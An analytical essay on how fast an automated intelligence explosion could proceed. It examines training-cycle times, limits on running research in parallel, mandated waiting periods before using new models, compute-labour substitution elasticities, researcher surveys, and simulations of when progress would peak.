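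A company can use better algorithms to train an equally good model sooner or a better model in the same time. An intelligence explosion needs both shorter training runs and better models, so the company has to split the gain between them. For example, if each generation of AI makes training ten times as efficient, the company could halve the length of the next run and still increase the model's effective compute fivefold.

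Suppose that training takes 90 days at first and halves with each cycle, while everything else, such as testing the new model, always takes 10 days. The cycles would last 100 days, then 55, then about 33, and would approach 10 days. If each cycle brought a fivefold gain, progress would rise from 2.6 times the recent pace to a limit of about 26 times. After a few generations, the fixed 10 days would take up most of each cycle. These numbers are invented, but they show why the slowest step today may not be the one that limits speed in the end.

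Ord also expects the time needed to train a new generation of models to reach some minimum. He suggests requiring AI companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining (the long first stage of training) and for post-training in which models practise on problems with checkable answers. These reports would at least show whether cycles are getting shorter.

### Research that has to happen in order

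Automating AI research could give a company millions of AI researchers, but more researchers don't necessarily shorten a cycle. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) argues that economists have overlooked this problem in their models.

A manufacturer that doubles all its workers, machines and land can make at least twice as much by doing everything twice, but in research, discovering the same algorithm a second time is almost worthless. Extra researchers therefore help only if they can divide the work into different useful tasks, do them at the same time and combine the results.

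Standard models include diminishing returns, but they still allow progress to reach any speed if there are enough researchers. They might assume, for example, that each doubling of the number of researchers makes progress only 40% faster, however many there already are. Twenty doublings, or about a million times as many researchers, would then make progress about 840 times as fast, and another twenty would multiply the speed by 840 again.

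Trammell finds this implausible and gives the example of a robot factory. No number of today's engineers, using today's tools, could double its productivity in ten minutes. They would have to find improvements, put them in place and test them, probably several times. An accurate simulation of the production line would let them test many changes at once, but without one they have to take turns testing them.

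He uses the term "parallelization technology" for tools like that simulation. Anthropic's agent teams, which coordinate many AI agents on one project, are another example. In his model, the amount of useful research depends on whichever is scarcer, researchers or the technology for using them all at once. He thinks researchers were usually scarcer in the past. Automation could reverse that by increasing the number of researchers much faster than the ability to coordinate them.

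Whether an intelligence explosion happens, and how fast, depends on how quickly parallelization technology improves. If it keeps up with the growing amount of research effort, an explosion can proceed as in the standard models. If it improves more slowly than research effort grows, but faster than the technology the researchers are working on, an explosion still happens but takes longer. If it improves only fast enough to sustain exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once without making progress accelerate indefinitely.

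This weakens a common argument for expecting an explosion. Researchers often compare how fast algorithms have improved with how fast the research effort behind them has grown. If algorithms have improved more slowly, both the standard models and Trammell's predict no explosion. If algorithms have improved faster, the standard models predict an explosion, but in Trammell's model the outcome still depends on parallelization.

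No company could run every possible experiment at once, however many chips it had. Trammell illustrates this with a model of 10 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. Even if each parameter could only be 0 or 1, there would be 2^(10 trillion) possible models, and light would take far longer than the age of the universe to cross a device large enough to store them all. Researchers therefore have to choose which experiments to run, and good choices depend on earlier results.

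A single experiment also has steps that must happen in order, because training adjusts a model repeatedly and each adjustment depends on the one before. Extra chips let a company run more experiments side by side, but shortening each one requires better technology, such as faster chips. If a discovery takes ten experiments in a row and each takes three days, it takes at least 30 days, whether the company has a hundred researchers or a million. A million researchers might gain more from each cycle by trying more options at each stage, but each cycle would take just as long.

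Coordination is the other difficulty. A million AI researchers have to avoid duplicating each other's work, learn from each other's results and agree on what to try next. Copies of an AI should find this easier than people, since they can share code and records and start with the same knowledge without years of training. Trammell expects this could bring a large one-time improvement, but not the ability to use an unlimited number of researchers.

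He also describes ways automation could speed up research without adding researchers. AI could become better at choosing experiments, and it wouldn't leave to found a rival company. Copies of a model currently tend to share biases, but future training could make them think more differently from one another than people do.

Thinking faster would also help. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) argues that new insights have to come one after another, so extra copies of an AI don't produce them sooner. But an AI that thinks 100 times as fast as a person could do a year of such thinking in less than four days, so human thinking time is a poor basis for a lower limit on the generation time. The AI would still have to wait for its experiments, and during a three-day experiment it would have the equivalent of 300 days to think.

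Trammell's argument gives a good reason to distrust models in which adding enough researchers can produce any speed of progress. It doesn't set a maximum speed, because better tools would keep raising the number of researchers a project can use. He proposes measuring that number by giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and comparing their progress after a fixed time. The results would show at what group size extra agents start to duplicate work, and whether better coordination tools change that size. He regards the question as important and barely studied.

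### Chips and factories

Improvements in hardware take much longer to feed back into research. Chan and colleagues describe manufacturing and construction cycles that last years. Ord estimates that it takes decades to develop a successor to EUV lithography, the method of printing the finest circuits on chips.

If a hardware cycle took two years, progress at 10 times the recent pace would require a gain of 20 orders of magnitude in each cycle. Two such cycles would require 40 orders of magnitude, which may be more than is possible on Earth. Hardware can still add to progress from software, but it can't produce such speeds on its own unless its cycles become much shorter.

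AI could shorten some of the wait by designing chips faster or simulating tests that now need a physical prototype. The time it takes to make and measure things is harder to reduce. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) points out that running experiments in parallel produces more results, but often doesn't produce the decisive result sooner. For example, a chip company could test a thousand designs at once, but it would still have to wait for the factory to make them.

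These durations depend on today's factories, though. Trammell allows that better tools, including better robots, might let people redesign and rebuild a factory much faster. Current construction times can therefore help predict the next few years, but they don't set a permanent limit.

### Waiting periods set by rule

If cycle time has no reliable natural minimum, a government could impose one. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed this in November 2026 in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. After training a new frontier model, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it for AI research. Amodei describes the wait as "a control rod that limits the speed of the AI automation loop".

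Even if training and testing took no time, a 90-day wait would allow only about four steps a year, and a 60-day wait about six. The rule wouldn't limit the size of each step. With a tenfold gain per step, progress could be 4 to 6 times as fast as in recent years, and with a thousandfold gain it could be 12 to 18 times as fast.

Anthropic has adopted a shorter version as an experiment. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making AI more capable. This would allow up to 26 steps a year. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, criticises the wait as hopelessly short. He assumes that dangerous capabilities might be six model generations away, in which case the waits would add only 84 days in total.

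The delay could be small even with the longer wait, because research doesn't stop in the meantime. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) tested the proposal in the AI Futures Project's latest model of AI progress. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about four months, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days. During each wait, the company continued its research with its best approved AI, which was only slightly less capable than the new one. These results depend on the model of AI progress, but it seems right that a wait slows the loop less if the previous AI is nearly as good at research.

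A rule would also need to specify what counts as a new model. If a company could keep improving an approved model through post-training without waiting again, much of the loop could continue at its old speed.

Another difficulty is that the wait binds only the companies subject to the rule. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leading country whose rival is six months behind and keeps racing. In the model, a waiting period in the leading country lowers the chance that its own AI causes a catastrophe but raises the global risk, because the rival can catch up when both countries have highly capable AI. The figures are illustrative assumptions, and the result might not hold if the rival were further behind or adopted the same rule.

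A limit on capability gains per month, which Ord lists among the possible restrictions on AI that improves AI, would limit the speed of progress more directly, because it would cap the size of the steps as well as their frequency. Regulators would need a measure of capability that they could apply before a company started using a new model. A company could also exceed the limit by accident if a training run produced a more capable model than it had predicted.

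## How scarce computing power and human work limit the speed

A million AI researchers would probably not make AI progress a million times as fast, even if they could divide the work perfectly. They would have to share a limited number of chips for their experiments, and they might have to wait for people to do whatever AI can't.

AI companies may soon have far more research labour but still be short of chips. Chan and colleagues estimate that if AI matched human experts at AI research and cost about as much to run as today's systems, a single leading company's chips could support the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. Such companies now employ thousands of people. How much faster progress would become depends on how well the extra labour can make up for the shortage of chips.

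### More researchers sharing the same chips

Let L be the amount of research labour at an AI company, K its computing power for experiments, and Y the speed at which its software improves. All three equal 1 today. Economists often relate such quantities with the Cobb-Douglas formula:

Y = K^a × L^(1−a)

The weight a, between 0 and 1, describes how important computing power is. If a is 0.5, 1% more of either input makes progress about 0.5% faster. With a fixed stock of chips, 100 times as much labour makes progress 10 times as fast, and a million times as much makes it 1,000 times as fast. Each extra researcher helps less than the one before, but with enough of them, progress could reach any speed.

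*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* applies this formula to a scenario in which 30 AI copies replace each researcher and think 30 times as fast. With equal weights, the faster thinking speeds up progress by a factor of 30^0.5, or 5.5. The copies partly duplicate each other's work, so 30 of them count as only about 8, which multiplies the speed by another 2.8. Together, the two factors make software progress 15 times as fast. The paper's median speedup is lower, at 8 times, partly because weaker AI systems would already have found some of the easy improvements.

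A more general formula allows for a hard limit. It assumes a constant elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another:

Y = [aK^ρ + (1−a)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

The elasticity, σ, equals 1/(1−ρ). When ρ is 0, σ is 1 and the formula becomes Cobb-Douglas. When ρ is negative, σ is below 1 and the inputs are complements, so a shortage of one limits how much the other can add to output.

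To find the limit, keep K at 1 and let L grow forever. Because ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards zero, which leaves:

maximum Y = a^(1/ρ)

With equal weights and a ρ of −0.5, the ceiling is 0.5^(−2), or 4, so no number of researchers could make software progress more than 4 times as fast. Tom Davidson's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025) gives these ceilings for several values of ρ. The table also shows the same formula's results for two finite amounts of labour.

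| ρ | σ | Speed with 900× the labour | Speed with 1,000,000× the labour | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (Cobb-Douglas) | 1 | 30× | 1,000× | None |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 17× | 109× | 1,024× |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 10× | 24× | 32× |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 4.8× | 5.6× | 5.7× |
| −0.5 | 0.67 | 3.7× | 4× | 4× |
| −1 | 0.5 | 2× | 2× | 2× |

These are speeds of software progress, so the speed-up for AI as a whole would be about half as large.

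Davidson considers a, the weight on computing power, less important than ρ and sets it at 0.5 throughout, but the ceiling is very sensitive to it. With a ρ of −0.2, raising the weight from 0.5 to 0.75 lowers the ceiling from 32 to 4, and reducing it to 0.25 raises the ceiling to 1,024. Using this formula to bound the speed of progress would require knowing both a and ρ accurately.

### Tasks that only people can do

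Human work could limit the speed even if chips were plentiful. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, divides AI research into many tasks, some of which AI can do and some of which only people can. The most research that a company can do is then:

maximum research capacity = L / (1−α)^(1/(1−σ))

Here L is the fixed amount of human labour, and α is the share of tasks that AI can do. The elasticity σ, which lies between 0 and 1, now describes how well more work on one research task can make up for less work on another.

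Suppose AI can do 90% of the tasks, in unlimited amounts. The company moves all its human researchers to the remaining 10%, so each of those tasks gets 10 times as much human work. If σ is 0, research can only go as fast as its scarcest task allows, and capacity rises tenfold. If σ is 0.5, having far more of everything else partly makes up for the shortage, and capacity rises a hundredfold.

| Share of tasks AI can do | Ceiling if σ = 0 | Ceiling if σ = 0.5 | Ceiling if σ = 0.61 |
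|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2× | 4× | 6× |
| 90% | 10× | 100× | 370× |
| 99% | 100× | 10,000× | 130,000× |

Tadepalli uses a baseline of σ = 0.61, taken from an Epoch AI model of how automation affects the economy, and considers values from 0 to 0.83. With 90% of tasks automated, the ceiling would be 10 times at σ = 0 and about 760,000 times at σ = 0.83. That range is too wide to be a useful bound, so someone would first have to measure σ.

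For simplicity, the formula also assumes that AI can either do a task or not do it at all, that people can switch to any task without retraining, and that the company always divides the work optimally. It also assumes that the elasticity stays the same however lopsided the mix of work becomes. This ceiling would disappear if AI could do every task, but Tadepalli's model always leaves some tasks to people.

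Even if this is right, the company may not have enough AI labour to get near the ceiling. Suppose σ is 0.5 and AI supplies 900 times as much labour as the human staff. With 90% of tasks automated, capacity rises 92-fold, close to the ceiling of 100. With 99% automated, it rises 841-fold, far below the ceiling of 10,000.

Research capacity is also not the same as the speed of progress. In Tadepalli's model, the level of AI technology, A, improves according to:

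dA/dt = δR^λ A^(1−β)

R is research capacity and δ is a constant. The exponent λ is at most 1 and accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work. If λ is 0.6, the value Forethought uses in its simulation, a hundredfold rise in capacity makes progress only 16 times as fast at first. A positive β means ideas get harder to find, so the percentage growth rate then falls unless capacity keeps rising.

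The model leaves out computing power for experiments, which Tadepalli acknowledges is one of the biggest potential bottlenecks. A company could run into both limits at once. If its research labour grew a hundredfold while its chips stayed fixed, the formula for labour and computing power, with equal weights and a ρ of −0.2, would give a sixfold speed-up.

The human ceiling rises as AI learns to do more. Tadepalli estimates how quickly using METR's time horizons. An AI's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that the AI completes in half of its attempts. By this estimate, each doubling of the time horizon would let AI take over about 60% of the work still left to people. If people's share were 10%, one doubling would cut it to 4%, and the ceiling at a σ of 0.5 would rise from 100 times to about 600 times.

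That estimate assumes that 96 test tasks resemble real AI research and that the tasks AI finds hard are the long ones. It still suggests that human work may not be the tightest limit. In 80% of Tadepalli's simulations, acceleration depended more on how quickly AI labour became cheaper to run than on how quickly AI took over new tasks.

The simplest version of this argument is Amdahl's law, which explains why faster coding alone can speed up researchers only to a fixed limit. AI 2027 objects that AI could also make the slow part more valuable. Suppose that researchers spend half their time running experiments and AI doesn't shorten that time. Speeding up the rest of their work could then at most double the pace of progress, but if AI also chose experiments that were five times as informative, progress could become much more than twice as fast.

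This is a good objection to Amdahl's law, which assumes that researchers need the same amount of each task as before. As an objection to Tadepalli's ceiling, it amounts to claiming that better choices of experiments multiply the value of all the other work. If so, the elasticity between choosing experiments and running them would be at least 1, and the ceiling wouldn't apply. Tadepalli accepts that the model leaves out an explosion driven by superhuman skill at choosing research directions.

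### How well labour can replace computing power

Sceptics of a rapid acceleration have borrowed estimates of ρ from other industries. Researchers at Epoch AI cited a study of American manufacturing that put the elasticity between labour and capital at 0.7. That corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4 and, with equal weights, a ceiling of 5 or 6 times. According to Davidson, economists' estimates of ρ range from −1.2 to −0.15, which would put the ceiling between about 2 and 100 times.

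Davidson gives several reasons why AI research might be less constrained than a factory. The factory data mostly cover the effects, within a year or so, of changing the ratio of labour to capital by about a factor of two, whereas automation could change it by a factor of thousands. Estimates over longer periods tend to be closer to Cobb-Douglas, perhaps because businesses eventually adapt their ways of working to the new mix. Fast-thinking AI researchers might reorganise their work in days or weeks. The studies also measure the effect of having more workers, not workers who are smarter or think faster.

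These are good reasons to distrust the low ceilings, but they don't establish a higher one. Davidson prefers a ρ between −0.2 and 0, largely because he considered what superintelligent researchers could do with today's chips and found a maximum speed-up below 10 implausible. He has also discussed this with AI researchers. But if a guess about the maximum speed-up determines ρ, we can't use ρ to work out that maximum.

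He argues that compute shortages within this range would matter little early on and a lot later. The table above partly supports this. With a million times as much labour, the speed-up varies from 24 to 1,000 across the range, but it already varies from 10 to 30 with 900 times as much.

Another approach is to imagine AI companies with far less labour. Chan and colleagues expect that AI progress would slow dramatically if there were a tenth as many researchers, or if they worked a tenth as fast, which suggests that more or faster researchers could speed it up a lot. But under the formula, the two effects can differ greatly. With a ρ of −0.5, cutting labour by a factor of 900 would make progress 240 times slower, while increasing it by the same factor would make progress only 3.7 times faster.

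Companies choose how many researchers to hire for the chips they have. If labour and computing power were strong complements, companies would stop hiring at about the point where extra labour stops helping much, so it would not be a coincidence if they were near that point today.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity from the behavior of AI companies. They collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from between 2014 and 2024, and looked at how the companies' mix of staff and computing power changed as the price of computing power fell relative to wages. If companies buy much more of one input when it becomes relatively cheaper, it is probably a good substitute for the other.

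Whitfill and Wu estimated an elasticity of substitution between labour and computing power of 2.58 when they measured computing power in arithmetic operations. If that estimate is right, labour is an excellent substitute for computing power, and scarce computing power puts no ceiling on the speed of software progress. With equal weights on the two inputs and computing power held fixed, 900 times as much labour would make software progress about 300 times as fast.

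They also measured computing power by the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models, which gave an elasticity of −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers would achieve nothing without more of these large experiments.

The answers are opposite because the two prices moved in opposite directions relative to wages. An arithmetic operation became much cheaper, and companies spent a growing share of their money on computing power, which suggests that they were substituting it for human work. But training runs grew so quickly that the price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. By that measure, companies spent a growing share on the input that had become more expensive, which suggests that they couldn't do without it.

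Neither estimate is very convincing. If the version based on operations were correct, accounting for the size of training runs shouldn't have changed the result, but the result changed completely. The version based on experiments has a serious data problem. Whitfill and Wu didn't have figures for how much computing power each company used for research, so they assumed it was always a third of what the company used for training, a ratio they took from a news report about OpenAI in 2024. The number of near-frontier experiments is therefore constant by assumption, and they warn that this could make the estimate badly wrong.

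The headcounts also include people who don't do research, and many of the wages were pieced together from job adverts and salary websites. Data on how companies divide their chips between research and training would help much more than reanalysing these 27 observations.

Whitfill has since worked with eight other economists on models of how AI could speed up AI research. In a note about that work, METR (2026) lists shortages of data, experiments and computing power among the things that could make an acceleration fizzle out. According to the note, the evidence for each is not overwhelming, and a rapid acceleration that lasts can't be ruled out.

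The two sides may be closer in their estimates than in their arguments. Davidson tentatively gives a 10–40% chance that effective compute will grow by at least five orders of magnitude in under a year without more hardware. Ho, who is more sceptical, gives software progress of that size a chance of roughly 15%, which is within Davidson's range.

### Doing more with each chip

Researchers need computing power mainly to run experiments, and better algorithms reduce how much each experiment needs. If algorithms become twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many experiments on models of a given capability with the same chips. The number of experiments would then grow along with the amount of AI labour, so a ceiling based on a fixed number of experiments wouldn't apply.

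That doesn't work if only experiments near the frontier are informative. The company would use the better algorithms in its largest models too, so a near-frontier experiment would still take up the same share of its chips.

Davidson replies that the world can run far fewer near-frontier experiments than it could ten years ago, because the largest training runs have grown much faster than the total supply of AI chips. If these experiments were the bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed, and he sees no sign that it did. This is a strong argument against the most pessimistic view. It would be weaker if companies ten years ago were short of good researchers rather than experiments, since the number of experiments could then have fallen a long way before progress slowed.

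Small experiments are a good substitute for large ones only if their results hold at larger scales. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, works well with GPT-3 but might not have improved GPT-2. A company that tested it only on small models could have abandoned it. But Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small experiments, and more research might improve these extrapolations. In Whitfill and Wu's model, learning the same amount from experiments a tenth of the size is equivalent to having ten times the computing power for research.

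AI could also choose better experiments. AI 2027 surveyed eight current or former researchers and engineers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, asking how much faster research would go if everyone at their company were as good as its best researcher rather than its median one. The median answer was 6.25 times as fast, with better choice of experiments alone accounting for a factor of 3.25. The respondents were friends of its authors, but it seems plausible that talent matters this much, and a formula that only counts researchers would miss it.

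Faster coding could also help companies use their chips better. A company usually divides its chips between several teams, because each team needs time to write code between experiments. If one team went from a fifth of the chips to all of them, AI 2027 guesses that it would work only about 1.5 times as fast, since many chips would sit idle while it coded. If AI made the coding almost instant, the team could work nearly 5 times as fast. AI 2027 estimates that this flexibility in assigning chips would make research as a whole 1.5 to 3 times as fast. AI could also watch every experiment and stop it as soon as the result was clear.

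Some research needs few chips. Fine-tuning uses a small fraction of a company's computing power, so AI labour could produce many more specialised models. Davidson argues that a shortage of computing power prevents an explosion only if it blocks every route to better AI, since researchers would switch to whichever route makes the best use of abundant labour. But some routes that need few chips, such as improving scaffolds, might quickly run out of improvements.

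The supply of chips is also growing. In the constant-elasticity formula, doubling computing power doubles the ceiling. If a company's computing power for experiments grew fivefold a year, as training compute has, a ceiling of 32 times would become 160 times after one year and 800 times after two. These figures would be too high if experiments have to grow with the largest training runs, because much of the new computing power would go into making each experiment bigger.

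AI labour could earn money to buy more chips, but factories can't increase chip production as quickly as a company can start more copies of an AI. A company that outbids its rivals can get more chips for a while, but this leaves fewer for the rivals.

### What AI researchers expect

The estimates of 2 to 20 times mentioned earlier come from Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025). The paper reports interviews from March 2024 with five current or former employees of leading AI companies about the scenario with 30 fast copies of every employee. Most named the time and computing power needed for experiments as the main constraint. One said that experiments already had to wait for chips.

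| Researcher | How much faster AI would progress | Gain from running smaller experiments |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5× over the next 3 years' worth of progress, 3× over the next 30 years' worth | 5% |
| 2 | 3.3× | More than from eliminating all bugs |
| 3 | 20× | 10× |
| 4 | 10× over 3 years' worth, about 3× over 10 years' worth | "massively speeds things up" |
| 5 | 3× over 3 years' worth, 5–10× over 10 years' worth | 15–20% |

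The researchers disagreed about how the speed-up would change over time, as well as about its size. Researcher 4 expected it to fade as progress went on, while researchers 1 and 5 expected it to grow. Their estimates of the gain from smaller experiments ranged from 5% to tenfold. One interviewee thought that choosing experiments almost perfectly "isn't that much better than what competent researchers already do", while another expected a few exceptional experiments to be worth far more than the rest.

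The scenario also assumed that computing power kept growing at its recent rate and that the company got extra chips to run the AI copies, so the answers don't show how fast progress would be with a fixed stock of chips. Allowing for the growth in computing power, the average answer of 5 times would mean that software improves 9 times as fast, slightly less than the tenfold figure in Forethought's later paper.

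The interviewers found all five people through their own networks and think the group best represents researchers who expect fairly fast progress. The interviews also took place more than two and a half years ago, before AI was writing most of the code at AI companies.

AI 2027 considered how much researchers would slow down if they had less computing power. In an informal poll of six AI safety researchers, the median answer was that they would work 40% more slowly with a tenth as much. Individual answers ranged from no slowdown to 80% slower. AI 2027 assumed a 60% slowdown at leading companies, on the view that research there depends more on computing power.

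They used this to estimate the effect of thinking faster. If everyone at a company thinks 30 times as fast, the company has only a thirtieth as much computing power for each hour of thinking. They guessed that this would cut its progress per hour of thinking to 22% of the previous rate. Thirty times 22% is about 7, so research would go about 7 times as fast. They guessed that having 30 times as many researchers would add another factor of 3, making research about 21 times as fast in total.

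In the same poll, the median answer was that 10 times as much computing power would make research only 1.18 times as fast. This fits the idea that labour and computing power are complements, since extra chips help little when researchers are scarce. The constant-elasticity formula matches both medians if the weight on computing power is about 0.12 and ρ is about −0.57. The ceiling on the speed-up would then be about 38 times. This ceiling is much higher than the one from American manufacturing, even though ρ is lower, because the weight on computing power is so small.

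A slightly different answer would change the result enormously. If the six researchers had said they would work 1.5 times as fast with 10 times the computing power, the same calculation would give a ceiling of about 400,000 times. At least one of them gave an answer that high.

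## When progress would be fastest and why it would then slow

An intelligence explosion can't continue forever, because software can't become infinitely efficient, chips need a minimum amount of energy for each calculation, and only so much sunlight is available to power them. Progress must reach its top speed and start to slow before AI reaches those limits. If we knew how far away the limits were, we could estimate when progress would peak and how fast it would be then.

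### Where an S-curve is steepest

The standard description of growth that runs into a limit is the logistic curve, which looks like a stretched-out S:

dA/dt = kA(1 − A/K)

A is the AI's capability, K is the limit and k sets the initial pace. While A is small, the term in brackets is close to 1 and growth is nearly exponential. As A approaches K, this term shrinks to zero and growth stops.

| A as a share of the limit | Percentage growth rate, compared with k | Amount added per day, compared with its peak |
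|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 4% |
| 10% | 90% | 36% |
| 50% | 50% | 100% |
| 90% | 10% | 36% |
| 99% | 1% | 4% |

Capability grows by the largest amount per day when it is halfway to its limit. Its percentage growth rate falls throughout, so by that measure progress is fastest at the beginning. If capability could double 40 more times before reaching the limit, it would be halfway there only after the 39th doubling, so the two measures put the fastest progress 39 doublings apart.

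A phrase like "10 times the recent pace" refers to the percentage growth rate, because it compares doubling times. That rate only falls along a logistic curve, so the curve can describe only the last part of an intelligence explosion, after something else has raised the rate.

Choosing a different measure of capability can also move the peak or remove it. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* gives the example of chess programs, whose Elo ratings have risen roughly in a straight line, so by that measure progress has no fastest moment. But an Elo rating is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, in which the ratio between two players' strengths gives the odds that one beats the other. By that measure, the same programs have improved exponentially, with a bigger gain each year.

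METR's time horizons have a different problem. Ord compares them to the average time a machine runs before it fails, which can become infinite even if the machine improves gradually. Suppose an AI makes 10 mistakes per 100 hours of work, and its developers remove one of them each month. It works for an average of 10 hours between mistakes at first, 20 hours after five months and 100 hours after nine. After ten months it makes no mistakes, so the average is infinite. A graph of this average would rise steeply at the end, although the AI improved by the same amount every month.

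An AI with an infinite time horizon would do the kinds of tasks in METR's test perfectly, but it might still be uncreative or slow to learn. Effective compute isn't a perfect measure either. Ord notes that even unlimited effective compute might not produce an AI that is good at everything, because much recent progress has come from training on problems with checkable answers, and many problems don't have checkable answers.

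### A long stretch at machine speed

Ord expects an intelligence explosion to go through four phases. In the first, people do the research and capability grows exponentially at roughly its old rate. In the second, AI takes over more of the work and the generation time falls, so the growth rate climbs. The third phase begins when the generation time can't get any shorter. Growth is then exponential again, but at a much higher rate that depends on how fast machines can complete a cycle. In the fourth, AI runs out of room to improve and progress levels off.

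The fastest growth in this account lasts for the whole third phase and has no single peak. To estimate how long that might be, suppose that each cycle doubles the AI's capability, the first cycle takes 110 days, and each later cycle is 10% shorter than the last, down to a minimum of 11 days. The cycles would reach that minimum after 22 doublings, or about 2.7 years. If 40 doublings were possible in total, the remaining 18 would take about six and a half months at 10 times the starting pace, assuming that the 40-doubling limit didn't slow progress until the end.

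This depends on each cycle multiplying capability by the same factor, which Ord considers plausible but doesn't try to prove. If each cycle added a fixed amount instead, growth would become linear once the cycles stopped getting shorter, and the percentage growth rate would start to fall immediately. If the gains per cycle kept growing, progress would keep accelerating even with cycles of a fixed length.

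### A simulation with a peak

Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden's simulation in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* has no minimum generation time. The pace of progress in it still peaks, because research becomes less productive as software approaches its effective limit.

The simulation starts at full automation with a fixed stock of chips, and it needs four inputs:

| Input | Low | Median | High |
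|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of software progress just after full automation, compared with 2020–2024 | 2× | 8× | 32× |
| Returns to research, r | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the effective limit, in years of AI progress at the recent pace | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Gain from extra labour, p | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The first input rests partly on the surveys of researchers described earlier. The second, r, is the number of times software doubles when the total research done so far doubles. The last, p, determines how much faster progress becomes if research labour suddenly doubles. If p is 0.3, progress becomes 2^0.3, or 1.23, times as fast. Davidson and Houlden got the 0.3 by multiplying 0.6, which accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work, by 0.5, which accounts for the importance of labour relative to computing power. They know of no good evidence for the 0.6.

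The simulation then repeats two steps. Each time software doubles, it calculates how long the next doubling will take:

next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(p(1/r − 1))

Each doubling also lowers r by a fixed amount, chosen so that r reaches zero at the effective limit. If r starts at r₀ with N doublings remaining, that amount is r₀/N.

With an r of 2 and a p of 0.3, each doubling takes 90% as long as the one before. With an r of 0.5, it takes 23% longer. The doubling time therefore falls while r is above 1 and is shortest when r has fallen to 1. After that, each doubling of software still doubles the supply of AI labour, but this no longer makes up for the extra work that the next doubling requires.

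The same rule shows how much faster progress becomes between full automation and the peak. Each doubling multiplies the speed by 2^(p(1 − 1/r)), so we can add up the exponents until r reaches 1. Treating the steps as smooth gives:

S = (N/r₀) × ∫(1 − 1/r) dr, from r = 1 to r = r₀

S = N[1 − 1/r₀ − ln(r₀)/r₀]

peak speed ÷ speed at full automation ≈ 2^(pS)

Twelve orders of magnitude of improvement are about 40 doublings. With N at 40, the formula gives these further speed-ups:

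| r at full automation | Doublings before the peak | S | Speed-up if p = 0.15 | Speed-up if p = 0.3 | Speed-up if p = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 7 | 0.6 | 1.06× | 1.1× | 1.3× |
| 2 | 20 | 6 | 1.9× | 3.6× | 13× |
| 3.6 | 29 | 15 | 4.6× | 21× | 440× |

(The simulation goes one doubling at a time, which makes these factors slightly larger.)

At the median r of 1.2, nearly all of the speed-up comes from the initial jump at full automation, and progress peaks after about two orders of magnitude of improvement. If r starts below 1, progress is fastest on the first day of full automation. But if r is 3.6 and the other inputs are at their medians, software would improve about 170 times as fast at the peak as in recent years, and AI as a whole about 85 times as fast.

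The most extreme values would make software progress 14,000 times as fast, with software doubling every nine minutes. Nobody could train and test a new model in that time. The simulation allows this result because it has no minimum generation time, so it can't establish a top speed.

Davidson and Houlden tested a version in which training runs have to get shorter as progress accelerates. Each time the pace doubles, the company uses one doubling of software to halve the length of training. The results barely changed, but this version still assumes training runs can become as short as necessary.

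The slowdown after the peak is gradual at first. With the median inputs and 40 doublings to go, software initially doubles every 11 days. The eighth doubling is the fastest, at just under 10 days. The first ten doublings take about three and a half months, the next ten about four months, and the ten after that about 20 months. The fortieth would take 70,000 years, so for practical purposes progress ends well before the limit.

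When progress is fastest also depends on how it is measured. In this run, absolute improvement per day is largest during the 34th doubling, but that doubling takes nearly four years, so few people would call it the height of an intelligence explosion.

Two assumptions have a large effect on the peak. One is what counts as a doubling of software. The simulation counts any improvement that is as useful as having twice as many copies of the AI. The paper estimates that doubling training efficiency is worth about two of these doublings, because the company also gets a more capable model. Twelve orders of magnitude of training efficiency would then be about 80 doublings of software. Doubling N has the same effect on the peak as doubling p, so at the median p, the further speed-up would be 13 times for an r of 2 and 440 times for an r of 3.6. (This also helps explain how software can double every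 three months in the simulation's baseline while effective compute from all sources grows only tenfold a year.)

The other assumption is that r falls steadily. Davidson and Houlden say this could easily be very wrong in either direction. With N back at 40, if r stayed at 2 until software was within one order of magnitude of its limit, progress would become 45 times as fast after full automation instead of 3.6 times. If r fell below 1 after the first few doublings, progress would barely accelerate further.

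### How strong the returns to research are

Whether progress accelerates after full automation depends on whether r is above 1, so it is worth looking at where the median of 1.2 comes from. The starting point is Epoch AI's estimate for image-recognition software, whose training efficiency doubled 1.4 times for every doubling of research input. Davidson and Houlden then made five adjustments:

| Adjustment | r afterwards |
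|---|---|
| More efficient training also produces more capable models | 2.8 |
| Post-training brings further improvements | 4 |
| Computing power for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers can no longer pick up easy gains from each new scale of hardware | 1.7 |
| AI uses up some of the remaining improvements before full automation | 1.2 |

The resulting r is close enough to 1 that a single adjustment can determine whether progress accelerates or slows. Without the adjustment for post-training, r would be about 0.8 and progress would slow from the start, while leaving out the adjustment for the scale of hardware would raise r to about 2.

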